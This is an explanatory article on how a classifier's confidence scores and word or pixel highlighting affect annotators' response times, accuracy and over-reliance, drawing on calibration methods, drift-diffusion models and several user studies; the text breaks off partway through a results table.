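# Model confidence, explanation quality and human response time in annotation

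## Confidence, explanations and response time: what is measured

Data annotators attach labels to items such as texts, images or recordings, usually so that someone can train or test a machine-learning model on them. In pre-annotation, which is now common, a model fills in a label first and the annotator only accepts or corrects it. The annotator may see additional information, such as the probability that the model assigns to its label or an explanation of what the label is based on. Researchers have run experiments on how this information affects annotators' speed and accuracy.

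An annotator has to label this film review positive or negative: "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb, the jokes are sharp and the ending is moving." A classifier, a program that sorts items into fixed classes, has already suggested "positive" with a probability of 0.93, and the screen shows the words *superb*, *sharp* and *moving* in colour. The probability is the model confidence. The coloured words are a local explanation, which accounts for this one prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast it with a global explanation, which covers the patterns a model follows in general. The annotator presses the key for "positive" after 4.2 seconds, which is the response time. If the screen then asks how sure the annotator is, the annotator's answer is self-reported confidence.

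The response time of 4.2 seconds is consistent with three explanations. The review may be easy, the coloured words may have led the annotator straight to the evidence that matters, or the annotator may have seen 0.93 and pressed the key without reading.

### Where the 0.93 comes from

For each review, the classifier computes a logit, a raw score that is large when it classifies the text as positive and below zero when it does not. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), turns a logit s into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.50 and a logit of 2.59 becomes 0.93. With more than two classes, the softmax function computes each class's probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

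That arithmetic does not ensure that the classifier is right 93% of the time when it outputs 0.93. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct.

Suppose the film classifier labels a hundred reviews with confidence 0.93 and gets 85 right, then labels another hundred with confidence 0.65 and gets 63 right. It is overconfident by 0.08 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Here it is 0.05. Calibration describes a set of predictions, so it does not show whether a particular review in the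 first group is one of the 85 labelled correctly or one of the 15 labelled wrongly. A classifier can also be well calibrated but useless. If half the reviews in a collection are positive, a classifier that gives every review 0.50 has a calibration error of zero but does not help anyone tell positive reviews from negative ones.

Overconfidence is common. On a set of small photographs, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 5-layer network of 1998 design closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network of 2016 design was more accurate but much too confident. Their explanation is that after a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still lower its error measure by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number fitted on labelled data held back from training. With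 a divisor of 1.5, the logit of 2.59 drops to 1.73 and the 0.93 becomes 0.85, which matches the accuracy on the first hundred reviews. The 0.65 drops to 0.60, which is slightly too low, because a single divisor cannot correct every bin. The suggested label stays the same, so annotators would see the same advice with a different confidence score.

Large language models complicate this because they answer in text. Researchers can still calculate the probability of a label by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each piece of its text, given the pieces before it. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, used this method for classification tasks in which the prompt contains a few labelled examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, had an average calibration error of 12.2%. Adding a small network that adjusts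 the score according to how well the model predicted the labelled examples in the prompt reduced the error to 4.5%. Part of the calibration problem arises late in training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy.

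A language model can also write "I am 90% sure" in its answer. This stated confidence may differ from the model's internal probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that, in instruction-trained models, stated confidence tends to be better calibrated than internal probability but is also too high.

### How the words get their colour

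LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. A word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. If the probability is about 0.20 lower for copies without *superb* than for comparable copies with it, *superb* scores about +0.20. The scores describe the linear model, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the classifier. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same review can highlight different words.

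SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the words, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's output for this review and a baseline output. Words are added one at a time, and a word's score is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. For example, a classifier might give 0.50 with no words, 0.40 for "not" alone, 0.10 for "bad" alone and 0.70 for the full review "not bad". "Not" changes the output by −0.10 if it is added first and by +0.60 if it is added after "bad", so it scores +0.25. "Bad" changes it by −0.40 if it is added first and by +0.30 if it is added after "not", so it scores −0.05. The two scores add up to 0.20, the difference between 0.50 and 0.70, and this additivity is the method's main advantage. Its main drawback is the amount of computation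 it needs. The 18 words of the film review form 262,144 subsets, so practical versions of SHAP use samples or shortcuts.

Attention weights come from inside the model. Most current text models are transformers, which repeatedly update their representation of each word by taking a weighted average over the words in the text. The weights in each average are positive and add up to 1. To colour the review, a researcher reads off the weight that the position used for the final classification gives each word. This takes almost no extra computation, but the result is hard to interpret. The weights have no sign, so a strong colour on *thin* doesn't show whether the word pushed the prediction up or down. A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and the researcher has to choose which to display. By the upper layers, the representation at *superb* also contains information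 from neighbouring words, so a weight on that position partly reflects those words too.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

The term "explanation quality" is vague without a stated standard, which may be faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier computed. A common test is to delete the words coloured in the explanation and measure how far the classifier's probability falls. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation as a reason for the label. Researchers often measure it by the overlap between the coloured words and the words that people marked themselves. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps with the task, which for annotation means more correct labels, less time or more of the model's errors caught.

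An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the explanation stays the same but the system behind it is replaced by one that reaches its decision differently. The explanation remains as plausible as it was but is no longer faithful.

Suppose the film review classifier was trained on reviews from a website where enthusiastic reviewers happened to write about the acting and disappointed ones did not, so its prediction depends almost entirely on the word *acting*. Colouring *superb*, *sharp* and *moving* is then plausible but unfaithful, because deleting all three hardly changes the probability. Colouring only *acting* is faithful and looks absurd, but it may still be more useful because it gives annotators a reason to distrust the 0.93 and read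 the whole review.

People's opinions of an explanation also do not reliably show how useful it is. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. In Schuff and colleagues' own crowdsourcing study of ten question-answering systems, automatic scores of explanation quality correlated poorly with human ratings.

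Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by their distance from real use. The closest tests are experiments with the people who actually do the task, followed by experiments with lay people on a simplified version, and then formal measures that involve no people, such as the deletion test. Realistic tests are fairly easy to run for annotation, since crowd workers label data for a living and a labelling experiment is fairly close to their ordinary work. Some experiments have used the annotator's speed as a measure of explanation quality, which only works if it is clear what a faster or slower response indicates.

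### What a response time can reveal

Studies differ in when they start measuring response time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), timing began when the prediction appeared for participants who saw only a prediction. For those who also got an explanation, which appeared word by word, timing began once the explanation was complete. Anyone who read along had done part of the thinking before timing began. Timing every group from the prediction would have produced longer times for the explanation groups, even if their behaviour was the same.

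Response time includes more than the time spent deciding. Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022), in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, divide it into taking in the item, deciding, and carrying out the response. In the quick laboratory tasks they discuss, everything except deciding takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, but reading a film review takes much longer.

A person can nearly always answer sooner by using less evidence, but will make more errors. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this trade-off in insects, rodents and primates. A slow, careful annotator and a fast, sloppy one may therefore be equally able, and, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy data* points out, neither speed nor accuracy is a measure of ability on its own.

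The drift-diffusion model accounts for response time and accuracy together. It describes a choice between two answers as a noisy running total of evidence. The total begins at a starting point z and drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while random noise moves it up and down. The person gives the correct answer when the total reaches the boundary at +a, and the wrong one when it reaches −a. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove, 2025) explains that the drift rate depends on the quality of the information and on how efficiently the person processes it, and that the distance between the boundaries reflects caution.

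With noise of unit size and a start exactly in the middle (z = 0), the model gives two short formulas:

- accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2va))
- mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va)

*Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives the general equations for other starting points. In the present notation, the probability of an error is (exp(−2vz) − exp(−2va)) / (exp(2va) − exp(−2va)). The equation for average time simplifies to (a · (1 − 2 × error probability) − z)/v, which is the average net distance the total covers, divided by its rate.

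The table applies these formulas to the film review. Times are in the model's own units, not seconds, and exclude the time spent reading and pressing the key.

| Situation | a | v | z | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Less caution | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Clearer evidence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Start shifted towards the AI's answer, AI right | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 97% | 0.44 |
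| Start shifted towards the AI's answer, AI wrong | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 64% | 0.79 |

Less caution makes the annotator much faster and clearly worse. Clearer evidence makes the annotator faster and better at once. It might come from well-chosen highlighting, or simply from an easier review. (Doubling caution instead, to a = 2, would also reach 98%, but in 1.93 units of time, four times as long.)

The last two rows describe an annotator who leans towards the AI's suggestion before weighing any evidence. Because the boundaries stand for correct and wrong, not positive and negative, this annotator starts closer to the correct boundary when the suggestion is right and further from it when the suggestion is wrong. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* makes the equivalent point about subjects who favour one side of a display, and so start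 closer to the correct boundary on some trials and further from it on others. Accepting advice without checking it is the limiting case, in which the starting point reaches the boundary for the suggested answer, decision time is zero, and accuracy is 100% on right suggestions and 0% on wrong ones.

Averages can hide these effects. Suppose the AI is right on 73% of reviews. The annotator with the shifted start then scores 88% overall, the same as at baseline, in an average time of 0.53 instead of 0.76, a reduction of nearly a third. But the error rate has fallen from 12% to 3% on reviews where the AI was right and tripled to 36% where it was wrong. An annotator with an unshifted start, slightly clearer evidence (v = 1.2) and slightly less caution (a = 0.83) would have the same overall accuracy and average time. Telling the two annotators apart requires splitting accuracy by whether the AI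 was right.

The "clearer evidence" row is also easy to misread, because reviews that are easy for the classifier tend to be easy for people too. This is called shared difficulty. High probability scores will then accompany fast, accurate answers even if the annotator never sees the score. Researchers can attribute speed or accuracy to the displayed score only if they test the same reviews with and without it.

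The diffusion model's usual assumptions, as *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists them, include a single stage of processing and fast responses. Real annotation hardly fits the first assumption when the annotator reads a review, looks at coloured words and then checks a score. There are exceptions to the second, and *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* mentions an application to a task that took several seconds per trial. For long texts, the model is probably more useful as a guide to which numbers to compare than as something to fit to the data.

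*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence of the lean for images. Participants were recruited online for what was advertised as a data-labelling job. In the first experiment, 46 people judged X-rays for fractures, pressing "agree" or "disagree" in response to a suggestion attributed to an AI or to other participants. About 65% of the suggestions were right. The researchers fitted a related model, in which the two answers race to a threshold, and found that participants started closer to "agree". The threshold was somewhat higher for AI advice than for human advice, and answers were 90 milliseconds slower. Participants therefore leaned towards accepting advice from either source and were slightly more cautious when it came from a machine, but the lean was much the larger effect. Every trial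 included advice, so the experiment did not measure how the same people would have done without it.

Advice can also change how fast evidence builds up. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged whether two aircraft were on course for a conflict. An automated recommendation slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, and when the aid was more reliable than the person, it also sped up the build-up for the recommended answer. Changing the rate produces much the same difference between trials with right and wrong advice as shifting the starting point does. Response times are one way to distinguish the two effects. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* shows that a moderately shifted starting point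 has almost no effect on answers slower than the median, whereas a changed rate can still bias slow answers.

### Right and wrong reliance

Splitting the results by whether the advice was right gives four outcomes, and the definitions of reliance follow from them.

| | Annotator accepts the label | Annotator rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's label is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
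| **The AI's label is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In the first X-ray experiment, participants agreed with 82% of correct suggestions and 26% of wrong ones, with human and AI advice combined. Under-reliance (rejecting correct suggestions) was therefore 18%, and over-reliance (accepting wrong ones) was 26%. Both rates are needed because annotators who behave very differently can have the same overall accuracy. For example, if an AI labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, an annotator who accepts every label catches none of the AI's errors and ends up with 90 correct labels. Another who rejects five of the correct labels and five of the ten wrong ones also ends up with 90, but catches half of the errors.

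*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that longer decision times were correlated with better resistance to wrong advice but also with more rejection of right advice, so they did not simply indicate more appropriate reliance. Reporting only one of these results would make people who answer slowly look either careful or stubborn. Harder items may explain part of these correlations.

The four cells also show what the annotator did, but not why. Someone who read the film review closely and would have called it positive anyway falls into the same cell as someone who accepted the label without reading the review. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that agreement may show that a person can tell good advice from bad, or only that the person and the AI happened to reach the same answer. In 20 of the 22 studies it reviews, participants answered on their own first and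 could then revise after seeing the advice, which makes the influence of the advice visible. In pre-annotation, this design would also cancel most of the time saving, since the annotator would have to label every item before seeing the suggestion.

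## Highlighted words and the rate at which annotators reproduce a model's labels

Hiding the model's label and showing only the explanation is another way to keep annotators from accepting the label without checking it. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, tried this with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a text in which the three words that mattered most to a classifier's prediction were highlighted in yellow, then chose the label they thought correct. The researchers measured how fast the workers answered and how well their labels matched the classifier's.

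The experiment is based on the premise that "faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding". If the highlighting lets people see at a glance why the classifier chose a label, they should reach the same label sooner and more often. This would be useful because researchers could measure the quality of an explanation during ordinary labelling work, without questionnaires or trained experts. Later experiments that highlight words by their attention weights are based on the same premise.

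### Bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann combine speed and agreement in one number, the information transfer rate:

information transfer rate = I(H, M) / t

Here H stands for the annotators' labels, M for the model's labels and t for the mean response time in seconds. I(H, M) is the mutual information, the number of bits that one set of labels provides about the other:

I(H, M) = Σ p(h, m) · log₂ [ p(h, m) / (p(h) · p(m)) ]

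The sum runs over all pairs of labels, and p(h, m) is the share of texts that the annotator labels h and the model labels m. If the two sets of labels are unrelated, p(h, m) equals p(h) · p(m), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

When two labels are equally common and disagreements are spread evenly between them, the mutual information depends only on the agreement rate p and equals 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). If annotators agree with the model on 80% of reviews and take 8 seconds each, the mutual information is 0.278 bits and the rate is 0.035 bits per second. If they agree on 90% and take 6.7 seconds with highlighting, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and the rate is 0.079 bits per second.

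The rate more than doubled, although agreement rose by only ten percentage points and the time fell by only 16%. Most of the increase comes from the mutual information, which nearly doubled. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, which gives zero bits, and each further point adds more bits than the one before.

The scale also depends on the number of labels. A choice between two equally common labels carries at most 1 bit, while a choice among nine carries up to 3.17 bits. An annotator who makes many mistakes with nine labels can therefore have a higher rate than one who makes few mistakes with two. For this reason, Schmidt and Biessmann compare explanation methods only on the same task with the same model.

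### What doubled

In one task, workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories. In the other, they labelled 1,024 film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. A simple classifier that weighs individual words and ignores their order had learned each task from other texts and was about 87% accurate on both. Nine workers labelled each text, and for each of them the software picked one of three conditions at random: no highlights, highlights from LIME, or highlights from a method the researchers call COVAR. The timer started when the worker clicked a button to reveal the text.

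LIME identifies words whose removal changes the prediction. COVAR scores a word by how closely its presence is associated with predictions of a given class across a large set of texts, then highlights the top-scoring words in the text at hand. It therefore picks words typical of the predicted class, whatever weight the classifier gives them. It is also faster, taking 0.014 seconds per text compared with 0.750 for LIME.

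| Task | Highlights | Correct | Mean time | Bits per second about the model's labels | Bits per second about the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | None | 61.7% | 8.67 s | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| Books | LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 s | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Books | COVAR | 65.9% | 8.12 s | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Film reviews | None | 78.0% | 8.91 s | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 s | 0.045 | 0.047 |
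| Film reviews | COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 s | 0.072 | 0.060 |

Both kinds of highlighting made workers faster and more accurate on both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. The gains were modest for books and much larger for film reviews.

Schmidt and Biessmann write that explanations "more than doubled productivity". This refers to the last column, where COVAR raised the rate for film reviews from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second, an increase of 113%. Without highlights, annotators took 8.91 seconds per review, so an hour of uninterrupted work produces 404 labels, 315 correct and 89 wrong. With COVAR they took 6.66 seconds, which produces 541 labels, 457 correct and 84 wrong. That is only a third more labels and 45% more correct ones. The rest of the 113% comes from the way mutual information counts accuracy. The published accuracies and times imply that each label carried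 about 0.25 bits without highlights and 0.40 with COVAR, a rise of 58%, and multiplying this by the gain in speed gives the doubling.

The measure in bits is somewhat justified if several people label each review and a computer pools their votes, because the value of each vote then depends on how much better it is than a guess. Someone who pays for labels by the hour and uses each label once should expect something closer to 45%.

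Colour alone might make people more alert or encourage them to skim, so the researchers also tried highlighting random words. This reduced the information transfer rate by 4.5% compared with no highlights, so the choice of words seems to matter. But they ran this check separately and only for books, where the real highlights had helped least. There is no comparable evidence of how much of the speed-up for film reviews came from the choice of words.

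### Copying a prediction that nobody can see

For film reviews with COVAR, the annotators' labels carried more information about the model's labels than about the true ones. Schmidt and Biessmann turn this comparison into a trust coefficient:

trust coefficient = [I(H, M) / t] / [I(H, Y) / t]

For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. The paper interprets a value above 1 as a sign that people trust the model too much. For books, the coefficient was between 0.946 and 0.959 in all three conditions.

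They also write that the coefficient captures how much time people spend deciding, and that it should be low if people are sceptical and take longer when the model is wrong. The formula does not do this. Both rates describe the same answers by the same people, so both have the same mean time t, which cancels:

trust coefficient = I(H, M) / I(H, Y)

Annotators who spent a minute on each of the model's errors would get the same coefficient as annotators who gave the same answers in two seconds. The published figures fit the shorter formula, since 0.072 divided by 0.060 is 1.2. The coefficient would reflect time only if it used separate mean times for reviews the model got right and reviews it got wrong.

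The coefficient is still useful without time. Suppose again that the two labels are equally common and errors are spread evenly. The coefficient is then above 1 when annotators agree with the model more often than with the truth. The model's label and the true label differ only on reviews the model got wrong, so the coefficient is above 1 when annotators give the model's wrong label on more than half of those reviews.

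Over-reliance can therefore be estimated from the published rates. If the classifier was 87% accurate on the reviews in the experiment, as it was on the full test set, annotators reproduced roughly a third of its errors without highlights, just under half with LIME and about 60% with COVAR. Annotators without highlights had no information about the model, so their figure reflects reviews that were difficult for both them and the model. The increase with LIME and COVAR is an effect of the highlighting. Annotators' overall accuracy still rose because the model was right on most reviews.

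The annotators could reproduce a hidden prediction because the highlighted words revealed it. For example, a negative review might complain that a *wonderful* cast and a *beautiful* score cannot save a dull film. If the classifier labels it positive, the highlights will probably be *wonderful* and *beautiful*, and someone who reads mainly the highlighted words will make the same mistake. COVAR selects words typical of the predicted class and may be especially likely to cause this effect, so its higher information transfer rate does not show that it was more faithful to the classifier than LIME.

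### Masked faces

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, applied the same premise to pictures. On Mechanical Turk, 62 people judged whether partly masked faces were angry or happy, and could also answer "I don't know". The mask showed only the pixels that an explanation method had ranked as most important to a classifier. Each face appeared ten times in succession, with 5% of the pixels visible at first and 60% at the end. Each person made 300 judgements, covering ten faces, three explanation methods and ten mask sizes, again without seeing the classifier's prediction.

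The three methods differ in how they score a pixel. Gradient measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would change the classifier's output. Layerwise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs. Guided BackProp also works backwards through the network, as Gradient does, but sets negative values to zero along the way.

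People were most accurate with Guided BackProp and least accurate with Gradient. The difference was greatest when about 15% of the pixels were visible, and it disappeared above 45%, when everyone could recognise the expression. At small mask sizes, people using Guided BackProp were also almost twice as likely as people using Gradient to give a label instead of "I don't know".

In this experiment, accuracy distinguished the methods, and response times added little. People answered quickly when almost everything was hidden, because they could see that they had no chance of answering correctly. They slowed down a little at around 15%, then sped up again once they had recognised the expression and kept clicking the same button. People therefore answered quickly both when they understood nothing and when they had already made up their minds.

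On faces that the classifier got wrong, people tended to give the classifier's wrong answer more often with Guided BackProp than with the other methods, at mask sizes between 6% and 19%. Biessmann and Refiano describe this as a trend and conclude that intuitive explanations can make people repeat a model's mistakes. But the trend may partly be due to people saying "I don't know" less often with Guided BackProp, which gave them more chances to answer wrongly. A better test would be the share of wrong answers among the labels people gave.

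The researchers then tested whether they could rank the methods without human participants. They fed the same masked faces to the classifier and measured how well it predicted the expression from the visible pixels. This produced no consistent ranking, and at some mask sizes Gradient, the worst method for people, ranked best. A shorter version, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), whose full title describes the two kinds of metric as "not correlated", reports the same comparison but leaves out the analysis of copied errors.

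That title is stronger than the evidence supports. The classifier was right on about 59% of the angry and happy faces in the dataset. Since 69 of the 114 faces were happy, a program that answered "happy" every time would have scored 61%. A classifier this inaccurate could hardly be expected to rank explanations reliably on ten faces. Its low accuracy also makes the success of Guided BackProp harder to interpret. People know what an angry face looks like, so a method that happens to leave the mouth and eyebrows visible will help them even if the classifier made no sensible use of either.

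Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the link between faithfulness and human performance more cleanly. Their 200 participants looked at curves and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The curves were artificial, so participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers had built the AI's decisions into the data, so they knew exactly which part of each curve mattered. They made highlights that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

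After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted 20 more decisions without feedback. They did worse at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large losses of faithfulness therefore make people's predictions worse, but a small improvement on a machine-only score may not affect them. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's decisions well above chance.

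### Wild bees, with the prediction on display

In real pre-annotation, people see the suggested label, so an explanation has to offer something beyond it. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) tested this with 1,200 crowd workers, who identified three easily confused species of wild bee from photographs. Everyone labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with AI assistance, then ten more alone. For half the photographs in each set, the model had given the true species a probability below 80%.

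The study had six groups of 200 workers, which differed only in the assistance they received. One group saw the predicted species, and another also saw its probability. The remaining four saw the prediction, the probability and an explanation. For two of these groups, the explanation marked visual features, such as a patch of orange fur, as relevant or irrelevant. For the other two, it was the three most similar training photographs that the model had classified the same way.

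All six groups were more accurate with assistance than without it, but adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy over showing the prediction alone. People did not learn from the explanations either, as accuracy returned to about its original level in every group once the assistance was removed.

Over-reliance did differ between groups, as the rates at which people agreed with wrong predictions show:

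| What the annotators saw | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and probability | 52.3% |
| The same, plus visual features (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| The same, plus visual features (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| The same, plus similar photographs (Gradient Similarity method) | 63.0% |
| The same, plus similar photographs (Representer Point method) | 69.1% |

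Compared with the group that saw only the prediction and probability, people who also saw similar photographs agreed with wrong predictions more often, by 11 to 17 percentage points, while those who also saw visual features agreed less often, by 5 to 7 points. This is the fairest comparison because every explanation group saw the prediction and probability too. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations tend to make people replicate wrong predictions, but their figures support this only for similar photographs.

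A plausible cause of these differences is that three lookalike bees with the same label are convincing evidence to a layperson, even when the label is wrong. A red or green mark on a patch of fur requires more interpretation and may have had less influence. Shared difficulty is an unlikely cause, since all the groups' photographs came from the same pool of 45.

The effect may also depend on how well annotators know the task. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes an annotation experiment in which explanations made people with little knowledge of the task more likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions, and people who knew the task well less likely to do so. An average over both groups could easily hide this difference.

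Highlighted words do not always increase reliance on a model when its prediction is visible. In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt summarise an experiment in which 200 people classified short texts as positive or negative with an AI's answer in view. Those who also saw highlighted words, a confidence score or both followed the AI less often and made more mistakes as a result.

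### Can speed measure quality?

If speed and accuracy indicate understanding, the best possible explanation is one that spells out the label. Suppose the highlighted words in every film review read "positive" or "negative", and annotators copied them in two seconds. Their labels would carry 0.5 bits per second about the model's labels and, if the model was 87% accurate, 0.22 bits per second about the true ones. Both figures are several times higher than COVAR's for film reviews, yet the annotators would have understood nothing about the film or the classifier. Only the trust coefficient, at about 2.3, would suggest a problem.

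Leaning towards the AI's answer has a similar but milder effect. In the earlier worked example, the shifted starting point would raise the information transfer rate by about 40%, solely because annotators would answer faster, but it would also triple their error rate on reviews that the AI got wrong.

The evidence on whether persuasive explanations actually speed people up is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations produced over-reliance without any gain in speed. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' grades with the help of a language model. They saw either a bare prediction or one with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive written explanation. Accuracy was about the same in every condition. Neutral explanations significantly increased reliance, and much of the increase in the explanation conditions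 came from people relying on wrong predictions. Response times were longest with the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

Other experiments also found that explanations slow people down or make no difference to their speed. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decisions, cases took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on the time, so speed could not have been used to tell good explanations from bad ones. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that adding an explanation to a prediction did not meaningfully change response time, but people took 1.6 seconds longer on the dataset with more facts to read about each case.

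Differences in the amount of reading probably explain much of the conflict between these results and those of Schmidt and Biessmann. Highlighting three words in a film review adds no text and can save the annotator from reading the rest, whereas a paragraph of explanation gives the annotator more to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighted features as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Even highlighting slowed these participants, because they had already studied the case and it could not save them any reading.

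In the same experiment, second decisions took about half as long (54%) when the AI agreed with the participant's first choice as when it disagreed, for every type of explanation. Explanations from a model that agrees with people more often would therefore look better on any measure that counts speed.

Speed is easier to interpret when accuracy stays the same. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the researchers told participants to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and excluded people who made many errors during practice. Longer explanations and new concepts consistently increased response times but had little effect on accuracy, so the extra time is a reasonable measure of effort. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports response times only for correct answers, which serves a similar purpose.

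*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) cites work by Wilson and colleagues, who found that highlighting the relevant paragraphs of privacy policies reduced annotators' time without changing their accuracy. That looks like a real time saving, unless over-reliance rose without changing average accuracy.

The premise is also weak on accuracy, because people can reproduce a model's answers without being able to explain them. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used. That may be good enough for someone who only needs labels, as long as the model is right. But someone who has to notice when the model is wrong needs to know what it relied on, and an average of bits per second does not measure whether they do.

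## When the classifier is more certain, annotators answer faster

Schmidt and Biessmann timed annotators but did not look at how certain the classifier was about each text. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) did so in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*. They used the same basic procedure of colouring words, hiding the model's label and timing the answer, and reported that annotators were faster on texts where the classifier gave the correct label a higher probability. They concluded that explanations are better when the classifier is more certain.

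If the same texts tend to be easy for both the classifier and people, annotators would answer faster when the classifier is more certain, whatever the colours show.

### Colouring words by attention

Bhan and colleagues proposed CLS-A (CLaSsification-Attention), a method for choosing the colours. It requires a transformer that predicts from a single position in the text. They used DistilBERT, a compact transformer with six layers, and trained one copy for each labelling task. DistilBERT places an artificial word, the classification token, in front of every text, and the classifier computes its probabilities from this token's final representation alone.

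CLS-A reads off how much weight the token gives each word in the last layer. That layer contains several attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights. A head turns the classification token into a list of numbers q (the query) and each word w into a list of the same length k(w) (the key). The weight is large when the two match well:

weight(w) = exp(q · k(w) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(u) / √d)

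Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over every position u in the text. A word's CLS-A score is its average weight over all the heads. With three heads and weights of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06, *superb* would score 0.16. The software then colours the words in shades of blue, darker for higher scores.

CLS-A takes much less computation than LIME or SHAP, but averaging across heads loses some information. A word with a large weight in one head and none in the others is highlighted only faintly. CLS-A also ignores the first five layers, on the grounds that later layers hold more abstract representations.

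Bhan and colleagues set all negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero to make them more comparable with attention weights, which are never negative. LIME and SHAP therefore coloured only words that supported the predicted class, while CLS-A could also colour words that counted against it.

### Three labelling tasks

The participants all worked at the same data science consulting firm. Up to three at a time sat in a room, separated from each other, and each labelled 100 texts by pressing one of two keys. In experiment 1 they judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the other two experiments they chose between film genres, either horror and comedy or action and drama. For each text, the software picked CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random scores to set the colours. Participants saw neither the predicted label nor its probability.

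| Experiment | Measure | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sentiment) | Mean time | 10.52 s | 10.83 s | 10.74 s | 11.21 s |
| | Correct | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| 2 (genre) | Mean time | 9.13 s | 8.72 s | 8.74 s | 8.79 s |
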